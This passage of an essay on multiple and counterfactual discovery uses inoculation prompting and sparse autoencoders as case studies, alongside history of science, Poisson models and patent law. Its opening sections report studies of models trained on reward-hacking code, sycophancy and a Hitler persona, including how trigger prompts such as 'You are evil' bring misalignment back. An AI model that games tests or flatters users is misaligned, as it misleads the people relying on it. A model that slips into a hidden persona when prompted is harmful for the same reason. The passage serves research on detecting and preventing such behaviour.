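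Wichers's team started from a different worry, that developers often reward the wrong thing because checking a model's work properly is expensive. They ran tests in four settings and measured whether how strongly an instruction brought out a habit predicted how well it prevented that habit.

| Unwanted habit | Training examples | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Code that passes the visible test by cheating | 0.57 |
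| Sycophancy | Maths conversations in which the user is always right | 0.57 |
| Toxicity | Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | 0.69 |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews that are positive whenever they mention ambiance | 0.90 |

The most striking result was in coding, where a Qwen model trained with either of two of the four inoculation instructions solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example showed cheating. In the restaurant setting, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading reviews. The sycophancy results depended more on the exact wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well.

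The correlations support the formula, but less strongly than the 0.90 suggests. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The team also included neutral and irrelevant instructions in the calculation, so part of each correlation may reflect the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant instructions. The prediction failed completely in a fifth case, where none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model cheat, yet some inoculated it well.

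A later replication gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sycophantic answers, and it then scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy. Training with a single inoculation prompt reduced the score to 5.6, averaged over nine such prompts. Drawing at random from three prompts during training reduced it only to 41.1.

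### How the trait comes back

Tan's team had already found that inoculated models behaved well by default, but that the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. The instruction "You write secure code" also did so to some extent.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Conditional misalignment*, where one experiment used a dataset that teaches a model to answer personal questions as Hitler would. When they trained GPT-4.1 on it without inoculation and asked its name in the format of the training questions, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without any instruction, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly 100% of the time, and they also did so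 at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

The results varied a lot between training runs. A different inoculation prompt did better, with the persona returning only under very similar wording. Training a model on its own answers also helped. In an experiment with false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

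This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). Because anyone can type an English instruction, Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new token that users cannot type, and removed the token before deployment. On their main tasks, when given the English instruction, models inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time, compared with at most 8% for models inoculated with the token. The token did not work against sycophancy or harassment.

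Other repairs have had mixed results. Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, mix in clean examples, some with instructions that negate the inoculation prompt. Africa and Holmes found that this kept more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation but left the English trigger working. Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a small add-on to the model's weights. They had noticed that prompts often failed to bring out emergent misalignment, perhaps because the untrained model refused. In Africa and Holmes's comparison, the add-on weakened the trigger on two of three models but erased the wanted behaviour.

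O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a model in advance that bad behaviour belongs to a special "quarantine" context. Ordinary inoculation prompting still did better overall. Inoculation prompting therefore remains useful, but it probably confines a trait to certain prompts more than it prevents the model from learning it.

### Whether the methods are the same

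The two original papers pass the first check easily. Both groups add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and remove it after training. Tan's team put the request in the system prompt, where developers place standing instructions. Wichers's team put it in the user's message, because early experiments suggested that this reduced the model's abilities less. Either team could have switched with a small change to its code, and either version could replace the other.

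The two teams got different results on mixed data. In Tan's backdoor experiment, where half the examples were innocent, the instruction worked only if it was true of the whole dataset. Wichers's team told a model to cheat on every example, including the half with honest solutions, and this worked well. Members of both teams discussed the conflict online after the release, and one suggested further experiments to resolve it. They disagree about when the method works, but it is still the same method.

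Preventative steering is a harder case. Runjin Chen and colleagues published it in July 2025, three months before the two inoculation prompting papers. They add a steering vector during training and remove it afterwards. The vector is a mean difference, as in several of the steering papers, but it pushes the model towards the trait developers want to avoid. In a blog post for Anthropic, Wichers and colleagues write that preventative steering can be viewed as a variant of inoculation prompting.

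Grant and colleagues tested how similar inoculation prompting and preventative steering are. They trained a model on "evil" answers and set the two methods to strengths that interfered about equally with a harmless habit. The model scored 91.9 for evil with neither method, 31.5 with inoculation prompting and 37.5 with preventative steering. The two methods look like close substitutes for preventing a new trait.

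The two methods performed differently when the model already had the trait. Compared with further unprotected training, preventative steering lowered the evil score by 61 points and inoculation prompting lowered it by 0.7. Single fixed prompts did somewhat better in other tests, but never came close to steering. During training, steering reverses the push towards the trait, while a prompt mostly reduces that push to near zero. Both methods fit the broad description "bring out the trait during training so that the model learns less of it", but they are different enough to count separately under any narrower one.

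Tan and colleagues mention, however, that Chen's team had also tried "preventative prompting" and found that it could in principle help with problems such as hallucination. That sounds very much like inoculation prompting. If the discovery is the idea alone of using a prompt this way, Chen's team has a claim to it too. The October papers added a wide range of tests and a rule for choosing the prompt.

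### When the groups learned of each other

According to a footnote in their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned that they were studying the same technique "late enough in the research process" that merging the projects made no sense. They agreed to coordinate the name and the release. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that Daniel Tan suggested the name after they learned of the parallel work, and in their blog post they credit it to Tan's team.

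This is better testimony than we had for the earlier cases, because the two groups agree. But both have an interest in this account, since each keeps more credit if they worked independently. The footnote gives no dates, so we don't know whether "late" means two weeks before publication or three months. If the account is right, each group had settled on the method before the contact, and the pair belongs under "shared ancestor" on the scale used for the autoencoder teams.

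The groups agreed to release their papers on the same day, so the shared date doesn't show that they reached the idea at about the same time. One of them may have had it months before the other. They also agreed on what to call the method, so the identical name isn't evidence of copying.

The groups' original reasoning is more informative. A member of Wichers's project explained in the online discussion that they had expected the method to keep the model obedient. They reasoned that if the prompt asks for cheating, a model that cheats is following instructions, so training doesn't reward disobedience. The researcher now thinks this theory was mostly wrong, and that the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data.

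Tan's team came to the idea more directly. Tan and his co-author Niels Warncke had both worked on the emergent misalignment paper. In one of its control experiments, a model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in the training data asked for it for a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Tan's team later argued that the request for teaching material had acted as an inoculation. The control has the same weakness as the method. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the classroom request brought out misaligned answers 7.1% of the time in GPT-4.1, though hardly ever in GPT-4o.

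These two routes make independent discovery plausible, but both started from the classroom experiment, which Wichers and colleagues cite as a demonstration that inoculation prompting prevents emergent misalignment. The groups also had a contact in common, Samuel Marks, who advised the Wichers project and whom Tan's team thank for feedback and discussions. It is unclear when those discussions took place, and they may simply be how the groups found out about each other.

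### Counting groups that share authors

Both papers cite a third piece of work as concurrent. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and colleagues have a model write answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour. They then train it as if it had written those answers under a prompt that permits the misbehaviour. They developed this for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The October papers covered only training on fixed examples.

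Two of the three papers that appeared within a month, the recontextualisation paper and the Wichers paper, share four authors (Azarbal, Gillioz, Nevan Wichers and Aram Ebtekar). Azarbal and Gillioz also advised the Wichers project on ideas and experiments. "Concurrent" is accurate about the timing, but it doesn't mean that separate people had the idea. If the people behind the Wichers paper had never existed, one group would have been left, not the two implied by counting each paper as a separate discovery.

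A quick way to catch this error is to link every pair of papers that share an author and count the clusters. The three papers form two clusters, which seems right. If we add the emergent misalignment paper and the one on preventative steering, though, the links look like this:

| Pair of papers | Shared authors |
| --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues; emergent misalignment | Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke |
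| Emergent misalignment; preventative steering | Owain Evans |
| Preventative steering; Wichers and colleagues | Henry Sleight |
| Wichers and colleagues; recontextualisation | Nevan Wichers, Aram Ebtekar, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz |

Now all five papers form one cluster, and the rule is too strict because it would count no independent discoveries among them. A shared author shows that an idea could have passed between projects, but we still have to ask what that person did on each one. Wichers led one paper and co-wrote the other, so it is easy to justify treating those two as one group. Sleight was one of four people who advised the Wichers project, and we can't tell from its list of contributions whether he brought the idea from the steering work. The most defensible count is two groups for inoculation prompting, with preventative steering as an earlier, related method that may have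 influenced one of them.

The same care applies to the tests from 2026. Tan co-wrote *Conditional misalignment*, Gillioz co-wrote *Shifting the Gradient*, and David Africa, another of Tan's co-authors, co-wrote both papers that use new tokens. These researchers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of a method they helped to introduce, so their criticisms are credible. But their results count for less as confirmation that the method works than results from outside researchers would.

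### Training, and what the case leaves open

The two papers came from different institutions within one small professional community. Their 18 authors all list an affiliation with an AI safety organisation, programme or company. Six of Tan's seven authors were at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that studies dangers from advanced AI, and the seventh was at the UK AI Security Institute. Wichers and Ebtekar were in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Five of their co-authors were in MATS, a mentoring programme where Alexander Turner of ActAdd has supervised projects. Turner also co-wrote the recontextualisation paper.

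Affiliations don't reliably show what people trained in, because they come to such programmes from many fields. CVs might well show that one of the 18 authors trained as a psychologist or a biologist, but that would mean as little as finding one neuroscientist among Anthropic's 25.

Inoculation prompting took few ideas from other fields. The word "inoculation" comes from medicine, but Wichers's team had the method before they named it. Tan and colleagues take the term "selective learning" from an encyclopedia of the science of learning, where it means the general problem of acquiring some things and not others. Neither term changes any step of the method. The ideas that shaped it, such as emergent misalignment and training under special prompts, came from recent research on language models.

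By 2025, people who followed this research were in a position to discover inoculation prompting, and at least two groups of them did, so there is reason to doubt that either group was indispensable. Both groups came from the same community, and there is no outside group to compare them with, so the case gives no direct evidence about whether an outside discipline would have found the method sooner or helped to expose its weaknesses.

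## From repeated discovery to whether a discipline was necessary

To show that a method didn't need a discipline, we have to find somebody who reached the method without it. When the evidence is a multiple discovery, the argument has three premises:

- Two groups found the same method.
- They worked independently.
- One of them lacked the discipline, both in its members' training and in the ideas it imported.

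If all of these are true, the discipline was not strictly necessary, because a group without it found the method and did not get the method from anyone with that background.

Even if only one group had found a method, that would be enough to show that neuroscience wasn't necessary, provided the group had used none. A second group that did use neuroscience only complicates the argument, because it may have passed something on to the first.

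People often check whether discoverers trained in a discipline but forget to check whether they used its ideas. Darwin and Wallace were naturalists, and neither had trained as an economist, but Brooke notes that each remembered Thomas Malthus at a critical moment. Malthus was an economist who had argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. The double discovery suggests that biology didn't need trained economists, but since both men used Malthus's idea, it is also mild evidence that the idea was necessary.

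### Which premise fails

The argument works for steering vectors and neuroscience. ActAdd and ITI were both published before RepE, and neither team appears to have used neuroscience, so neuroscience was not strictly necessary for steering. ActAdd and RepE are weaker evidence. RepE borrows openly from neuroscience and ActAdd doesn't, but RepE built on ActAdd, so the two were not independent.

The argument fails for language research. ActAdd and ITI were written mainly by people who had come from other fields, so a career in language processing was probably not required. But both papers cite PPLM and the 2022 sentence vectors, which came out of language research. Unless all those citations were afterthoughts, both teams had the discipline's ideas.

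Every sparse autoencoder team used sparse coding and had a member from neuroscience or a field close to it. Without a team from outside the discipline, this case can't show whether neuroscience was necessary, even if the teams worked independently. The shared drafts weaken that claim too.

Nobody tested whether sparse coding would have been applied to language models without neuroscience, so its history doesn't show that neuroscience was necessary. By 2022 an engineer could have learned sparse coding from a textbook and might have done the same work. Whether a discipline is necessary can also change over time. Neuroscientists may have been needed to invent sparse coding in the 1990s but not to apply it to language models 25 years later.

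### A discipline can matter without being necessary

Even if we find a group that managed without the discipline, the discipline may still have made a large difference. A simple model shows how large that difference could be.

Imagine that many people could find a method over the next two years, and that each has a small, independent chance of doing so. The number who find it then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If the average number of discoveries is μ, the chance of exactly k discoveries is

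P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With an average of two discoveries, the chance of none is e⁻², or 14%, and the chance of exactly one is 27%. That leaves a 59% chance of two or more, so multiple discovery is the normal outcome.

Now suppose that people from one discipline account for 1.5 of that average of two discoveries, and everyone else for 0.5. Removing the discipline raises the chance that nobody discovers the method from 14% to 61% (e^(−0.5)), even though with the discipline, the method would usually have been discovered more than once.

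| Discipline's part of the average of 2 | Chance of no discovery without it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 100% |

The chance of a multiple is 59% in every row, so we can't tell from a multiple alone which row we are in. Knowing who the discoverers were helps more. An independent discoverer from outside the discipline rules out the last row, where the discipline is strictly necessary, but none of the others. Even when the discipline supplies 1.5 of the expected discoverers, about 55% of multiples include at least one outsider.

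If an outsider really did discover a method independently, that method would have arrived without the discipline. But a funder is deciding about methods that nobody has found yet, and for those the relevant figure is the discipline's share of the average.

### Fitting the model to history

The historian Derek de Solla Price applied this model to multiple discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get several, and some get none. The average is one hand per apple, and the results look a lot like Merton's list of 264 multiples:

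| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Apples with that many hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The model fits small multiples well but large ones poorly. It also predicts 368 apples with one hand on them and 368 with none, but neither figure can be confirmed from Merton's list because it contains only multiples.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton spent years extending this work. In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton (2004) distinguishes four explanations of discovery: logic, genius, chance and the spirit of the age (the zeitgeist). Merton's account belongs with the last, and Simonton thinks the Poisson pattern counts against it. Discoveries with a single discoverer outnumber multiples of every size, and pairs outnumber all larger multiples put together. Simonton (2018) argues in *Is isolation or networking the pathway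 to genius?* that if the age made discoveries inevitable, those with many discoverers should be far more common than those with two. He concludes that the idea of social determinism is "dead and buried", and that physics would look very different if Newton or Einstein had died in infancy.

The first conclusion is fair against the strongest form of determinism, since with an average of 1, somebody makes any given discovery only 63% of the time. But the conclusion about Newton does not follow. In Price's model the pickers are interchangeable, and removing one of the thousand raises the chance that a given apple stays on the tree by less than 0.05 percentage points. To show that Newton was different, we would need evidence about Newton, which a count of multiples doesn't provide. Chance is also compatible with near-inevitability. If the average is 5, each discovery is a matter of luck, but somebody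 makes it more than 99% of the time.

Even if the model fits the multiples well, that fit can't show whether a discipline was necessary. In 1986 Simonton simulated six versions of the model, in which, for example, researchers heard about each other's successes and failures or had different chances of success. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. We need the second figure to say what would happen without a discipline.

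Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner criticised the assumption of independence in 1983. They argued that scientists who hear of a discovery stop looking for it, so each discovery makes another less likely. This fits well with Simonton's figures, which show that the average gap between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the 16th century to about two years in the 20th, as news travelled faster. In AI research, where preprints circulate within days, a second group more than a few months behind would usually hear about the first and change its plans. Most multiples will therefore be nearly simultaneous, however easy or hard the method was to find.

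Li and colleagues found that the Poisson curve also fails for large multiples, which are more common than it predicts. This was true of all four datasets they examined: Merton's list, Simonton's longer one, 880 multiples from a database of protein structures, and 624 that a language model helped pick out from a huge collection of papers. Whitty had not expected a Poisson model to work in mathematics at all.

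One likely reason for the long tail is that some discoveries are much easier than others. Suppose that half of all methods have an average of 0.2 discoverers and half have an average of 3.8, keeping the overall average at 2. About 98% of multiples then come from the easy half. If one discipline supplies three-quarters of the discoverers, the chance of missing a multiple without that discipline is about 40%, compared with 61% when every method is equally hard. So a multiple is some evidence that outsiders would have found the method anyway, but a 40% chance of missing it is still far too high to call the discipline unimportant.

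Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their data can't establish this, because counting papers can't show how often the conditions were right but nobody made the discovery.

### What the record leaves out

The record of multiples is also distorted, in both directions.

Groups that are beaten to a result often stop and publish nothing. Suppose that the average of 2 discoveries is spread evenly over two years, and that after the first paper appears, every group that can't publish within a month gives up. The chance that the record shows a second paper falls from 59% to about 7%. A historian would then see mostly singletons, although most of the discoveries would have been made at least twice if every group had carried on.

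This can make a discipline look more necessary than it is. Suppose outsiders reach the method just as often as insiders but take three months longer to write it up, perhaps because they don't know what reviewers in the field expect. If the discoveries are spread over two years, the outsiders still publish first in about 44% of cases instead of half, so the distortion is small. It would be much larger if one paper prompted all the groups to start at once and they reached the method within a few weeks of each other. Insiders would then nearly always publish first, and the outsiders' discovery would go unrecorded.

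Relabelling near-misses as the same discovery also inflates the count. Simonton gives the example of steam turbines, whose designs differed so much that it means little to call them one invention. He also cites the achromatic lens, which combines two kinds of glass to avoid coloured fringes. Lists credit it to Chester Moore Hall in 1728 and John Dollond in 1758. But Dollond, already working on the problem, had learned indirectly that Hall had solved it. Even if he learned nothing about the design, it helps a great deal to know that a problem has a solution.

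Fame also inflates the count, because people search for precursors of methods that everyone uses. Researchers went back to the smile vectors of 2016 because steering language models had become popular, and nobody does this for failed techniques. The distortions don't cancel out, because obscure methods tend to look like singletons and famous ones like multiples. Anyone who studies only famous methods therefore tends to overestimate how easily the field could have done without a given group.

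Alignment researchers post interim reports and half-finished replications, so some groups that would have vanished from the record of another field are still visible. This openness also makes it easier to mistake a suggestive post for a full discovery. The protein database avoids part of this problem because its multiples come from a similarity score applied to every structure, though somebody still had to choose 50% similarity as the cut-off.

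### Two answers to the same paper

Even in a complete record, simultaneous discoveries could share a cause. Both sparse autoencoder papers of autumn 2023 were responses to *Toy Models*. Suppose that an average of 2 groups would try the method after *Toy Models*, but only 0.1 over the same period without it. Two or more papers would then appear 59% of the time, but without *Toy Models* there would be a 90% chance of none. The two papers are evidence of what followed from *Toy Models*, but they don't show whether the field could have done without it.

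An older case has the same structure. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing worked out different definitions of what can be computed. Li and colleagues treat both as reworkings of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems on the limits of proof, and point out that science would still have advanced if Church's framework had won. That seems right, and it makes Turing look replaceable, but not Gödel, because both men started from Gödel's work.

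A common cause can also lie in how a problem is posed. Herbert Simon, who studied problem-solving, asked eight applied mathematicians over lunch for a smooth function to fit data that followed one simple curve for large values and another for small ones. According to Simonton, five of them found it within minutes, without knowing what the data were. Their function was the formula for the radiation of hot bodies that had won Max Planck a Nobel Prize. This doesn't show that mathematicians could have managed without physics, because Simon gave them clean data and a well-posed question, and physicists had taken years to arrive at both.

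To test whether a common ancestor was necessary, we need to find someone who did similar work without it. The best evidence that the field didn't need *Toy Models* is earlier work by Yun's team, which suggests that the field could have reached something close to sparse autoencoders anyway. But Olshausen, a neuroscientist, was on that team, so the same evidence makes neuroscience look more important.

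Citation data from Li and colleagues is weak evidence about whether outside disciplines matter. They found that a highly disruptive paper belongs to the same field as its most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% if fields matched at random. They take this to mean that breakthroughs usually come from within a line of research. But ordinary papers also mostly cite their own field, so a random match is the wrong comparison. The most-cited reference may also have little to do with a paper's decisive idea, which could come from a less-cited work in another discipline.

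### Kuhn and the conservation of energy

Some historians doubt that there are many real multiples. They suspect that a loose description can make almost any set of related findings look like a simultaneous discovery.

The standard case is the conservation of energy. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, published a paper on twelve men who had each grasped essential parts of the principle, mostly between 1830 and 1850. Kipnis (2008) lists Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding, Hermann von Helmholtz and Sadi Carnot among them. Kuhn suggested that three influences had prepared them: an interest in engines, new experiments that turned one force into another, and a "philosophy of nature" in which all forces were one.

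In *The Conservation of Energy*, Bowler and Morus (2020) ask whether these men found the same thing. In his 1824 book, Carnot explained a steam engine by the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one, and held that no heat disappears, just as a water mill uses up no water. Joule held that heat and work turn into each other, and measured the rate. By his 1845 figure, a weight of 890 pounds falling one foot could warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. On the central question of whether an engine uses up heat, Carnot in 1824 and Joule reached opposite conclusions. Carnot later changed his mind, but only in manuscripts he never published.

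The men were also less isolated than the usual account suggests. *Kuhn Revisited*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, expands the list to twenty pioneers and reports that nearly all of them had met some of the others or knew their work. It also reports that the chemist Justus von Liebig prompted both Mayer and Helmholtz to think about where animals get their heat and capacity for work, through his muddled critique of the idea that living things run on a special vital force.

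The case also shows how a discipline can contribute indirectly. Joule was a brewer's son who wanted to know how much work an electric motor could do for each pound of zinc its battery consumed. He didn't need a Romantic philosophy of nature to ask that. But his motors depended on electromagnetism, which Hans Christian Oersted had discovered in 1820. Oersted had been looking for a link between electricity and magnetism because, as a follower of that philosophy, he was convinced there had to be one. We would miss this influence if we looked only at Joule's own training and reading. Still, someone else might well have found the link without the philosophy, so calling it necessary would be too strong.

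We can still use multiples as evidence despite the historians' objection, but describing a discovery loosely makes it easier to say that two groups found the same thing and weakens the conclusion we can draw from it. If "energy conservation" covers both Carnot's book and Joule's experiments, their work shows only that somebody would have connected heat with work. Likewise, if "steering" covers everything from PPLM to function vectors, the repeated discoveries show only that somebody would have found some way to control a model through its activations.

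### The comparison with patent law

For a century, American courts have treated simultaneous invention as possible evidence that an invention was obvious. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field.

In 1925 the Supreme Court considered a patent on equipment for moving wet concrete around building sites. Several engineers and builders had independently developed such equipment within a fairly short time. The court called this "persuasive evidence" that the invention took only ordinary engineering skill (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Simultaneous Invention as Secondary Evidence of Obviousness*, 2019).

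Later courts have been more cautious. In *Ecolochem v. Southern California Edison* (2000), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, cited earlier rulings that gave near-simultaneous invention different weight. One called it strong evidence of the level of skill in a field, "though not determinative" of obviousness. Another, which the legal blog Patently-O (2008) quotes, held that it "may or may not be an indication of obviousness". Patently-O adds that the court seems to have used such evidence much less often than other indirect signs, such as industry praise.

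The comparison supports the view that individual teams are often replaceable, but not that disciplines are. A court compares an inventor with other people who have ordinary skill in the same field. If several engineers invent the same concrete chute, other engineers could probably have invented it too, but this doesn't show whether a chemist could have. Courts also assume that the ordinary practitioner knows the earlier published work. A common ancestor is therefore not a problem for their test, which concerns what followed from that work. By this standard, sparse autoencoders might have looked fairly obvious after *Toy Models*, which had described the task as a standard problem.

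### Whether any one team is critical

The commenter who saw a multiple discovery in the 2023 sparse autoencoder papers said that no one team was critical, and concluded that slowing this research would require stopping all the teams.

Suppose that four equal teams each contribute 0.5 to an average of 2 discoveries. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 86%. If one team stops, the chance falls to 78%, and if two stop, to 63%. So the commenter is right that the method would probably still be discovered without any single team, though losing one slows the research by removing a quarter of the effort. But if three of the four teams rely on the same discipline, losing that discipline leaves an average of 0.5 and a 61% chance of no discovery, so a discipline can be critical even when no single team is.

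Merton asked how much duplication is worth paying for, and thought that at some point another group must add too little. In this example, a fifth team would raise the chance of success from 86% to 92%. The calculation changes if the existing teams could all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that their shared approach can't solve the problem. The four teams then have a 61% chance of success. A fifth team like the others raises this to 64%, while a fifth team whose different training lets it work on the problem even if the shared approach can't solve it raises it to 76%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a funder might pay for an outside discipline even after learning that the last few methods didn't need one.

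## Estimating how much later the method would have come

If nobody finds a method within two years, someone will probably still find it in the third year or the tenth. The absence of a given group, paper or discipline would therefore usually delay a method rather than prevent it, and the counterfactual delay is how much later the method would have arrived.

Suppose that two groups are working on a problem and that each finds the method at a rate of once a year. In any given week, each group has the same small chance of success, however long it has been trying. If the rates are λ₁ and λ₂, the chance that neither group has succeeded after t years is e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t), and

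average wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂).

The average wait is six months with both groups and twelve with only one, so removing a group delays the method by six months on average. Half the time the removed group would have come second and there is no delay, but when it would have come first, the method arrives a year later on average.

More generally, if a group or discipline supplies a share s of the total rate, then

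delay = s/(1 − s) × average wait with everyone present.

If the average wait is six months, losing one of four equal teams delays the method by two months, while losing a discipline that supplies three-quarters of the total rate delays it by eighteen. The delay grows without limit as s approaches 1, the value at which the discipline is strictly necessary.

The constant rate is the model's weakest assumption. A group that has worked on a problem for a year has usually ruled some things out, and is closer to an answer than a group that started last week. If the leader drops out just before succeeding, a well-advanced runner-up would probably succeed sooner than the model predicts.

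### What a gap of 19 days measures

Cunningham and colleagues posted the first version of their sparse autoencoder paper on 15 September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues published theirs on 4 October. The gap is 19 days, or 20 if we count to Anthropic's announcement.

If neither team affected the other's timing, the gap between the two papers is how much longer people would have waited for a paper like this without Cunningham's team. By this measure, removing Anthropic's paper would have caused no delay, because Cunningham's was already out.

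A single gap of 19 days doesn't show that the method was so easy that losing any one team would have delayed it by only a few weeks. If the average wait for the remaining team had been a full year, a gap of 19 days or less would still have happened about 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from five days to two years.

Gaps between publication dates also tend to be too short, because the slowest groups give up. Teams partly choose when to publish, and these two had read each other's drafts, so either could have hurried or held back, although there is no sign that either did.

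### Removing *Toy Models* instead

The gap can't tell us what it would have cost to lose *Toy Models of Superposition*, because both teams started from it. For that we need a model with two stages, in which somebody poses the problem and then somebody solves it:

average wait = 1/a + 1/b

Here a is the rate at which people pose the problem in a form that others can work on, and b is the combined rate at which groups then solve it. Removing *Toy Models* lowers a, and removing one of the 2023 teams lowers b. The 19-day gap is evidence only about b.

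We have only Yun's team to go by in estimating how much later the method would have come without *Toy Models*. It was the only known group to apply dictionary learning to a transformer in the roughly four years between Google's release of BERT in 2018 and *Toy Models*. One success in four years suggests an average wait of about four years. Conjecture had its first results within three months of *Toy Models*, so on these figures the paper brought the method forward by nearly four years.

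The four-year estimate is very uncertain, since one success in four years is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from nine months to more than a century. Interest in language models also jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so many more people would have been looking for the method from 2023 onward. A delay of one or two years seems more plausible than four.

The estimate also depends on exactly what we imagine removing from history. If Anthropic had done the research behind *Toy Models* but kept it private, its own team would probably still have tried autoencoders.

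| What we remove | Who is left | Rough delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cunningham's paper | Anthropic's team | 19 days |
| Anthropic's October paper | Cunningham's team | None |
| *Toy Models* as a publication | Anthropic's team and its ideas | Up to about ten months |
| *Toy Models* and the research behind it | Groups like Yun's | Perhaps a year or two, very uncertain |

The last two rows start from Conjecture's December 2022 report, the first public result with a sparse autoencoder. Ten months is the gap between that report and Anthropic's paper, and it is a good estimate only if Anthropic would have moved at the same speed without seeing Conjecture's results.

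### Discovery and uptake

Yun's team had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer by March 2021, which is a case for putting "none" in every row. But few people used the method until the autumn of 2023, so we have to separate delay in discovery from delay in uptake (how much later other people would have started using it).

The 2021 paper was not obscure. Yann LeCun, among the best-known researchers in machine learning, co-wrote it, and Synced (2021), a technology news site, covered it within weeks as the work of "a Yann LeCun team". Yun and colleagues presented it at a workshop, released their code, and built a website where readers could explore the features.

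The wave of adoption came two and a half years later. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a version of a report that Anthropic first published in May 2024, lists Yun's work among the foundations but attributes the excitement to later papers, chiefly those by Bricken and Cunningham. The follow-up work it cites includes autoencoders for image models and an Othello-playing model, and open-source autoencoders for GPT-2. Yun's work had a little uptake before then. While Anthropic's public results were still limited to toy models, the blogger credwood, in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, judged Yun's work the most promising so far and reused its code.

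The delay has several possible causes, and one case can't separate them. Yun's team offered the method as a visualisation tool, while *Toy Models* gave researchers a reason to think that a network's real units were hidden and that dictionary learning might find them. Yun's algorithm was also slow, and the people who later became enthusiastic about the method mostly read other literature. ChatGPT may have mattered more than any of these.

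*Timing Technology*, an essay about start-ups, argues that this pattern is normal and that good ideas usually exist long before anyone succeeds with them. Engineers foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus and sold it to Facebook in 2014, thought somebody could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but "nobody was paying attention". The essay also quotes a reply, attributed to the mathematician Lawrence Shepp, to the complaint that somebody else had found a result first: "Yes, but when I discovered it, it stayed discovered." Because the essay draws heavily on famous successes and their forgotten predecessors, it can't show how often a neglected idea stays neglected.

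By that standard, the teams of 2023 may have greatly sped up the method's adoption while doing little to speed up its discovery.

### Which discoveries were most ahead of their time

Most estimates of how much later a discovery would otherwise have come are informal, and two online discussions show how hard they are to defend. In *Which scientific discovery was most ahead of its time?*, Richard Ngo (2019) asked for discoveries that nobody else would have made for a long time, and suggested adjusting for the pace of science, so that a decade's head start in the 20th century would count for about as much as half a century in ancient Greece.

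One person answered with the example of general relativity, which a physicist had told them would have waited until the 1970s without Einstein. Another objected that David Hilbert was also working on the final equations in 1915 and that Einstein beat him by only days. The first replied that Hilbert was finishing a theory Einstein had started. Einstein had proposed its central principle in 1907 and, with Marcel Grossmann, had published the idea of curved spacetime in 1913.

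Both were partly right. Removing Einstein in 1914 might have delayed general relativity very little, whereas removing him in 1906 might have delayed it by decades. Hilbert's near-tie is no evidence against the longer delay, and treating it as evidence repeats the mistake of judging *Toy Models* by the 19 days. The person who offered the 1970s date admitted it was hearsay.

Another reply pointed out that a long delay need not mean that a discovery was difficult. Morley's theorem, which is about dividing each angle of a triangle into three, went unnoticed for about 2,000 years after the Greeks developed the geometry it belongs to. Few people needed the result, and without Frank Morley it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

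John Wentworth (2024) took up the same question in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?*, arguing that researchers who want to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making, but that people compile lists of multiples instead. One suggested example was Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work Wentworth knew of was 20 years older and lacked the core ideas, and nobody seemed to have come much closer in between.

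Wentworth also suggested special relativity. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thought that someone else would have found it, but not for at least ten years, whereas Einstein later wrote that it had been "ripe for discovery in 1905". Either view could be biased, because Einstein may have been modest and Isaacson may have been generous to his subject.

The most useful reply to Wentworth was that a singleton is hard to verify unless people neglected it for a long time. When a discovery spreads at once, as Shannon's did, potential rivals drop the problem, and we never learn how long they would have taken. We can find out only if they keep working because they don't know about the discovery. The standard example is Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which other scientists rediscovered 35 years later.

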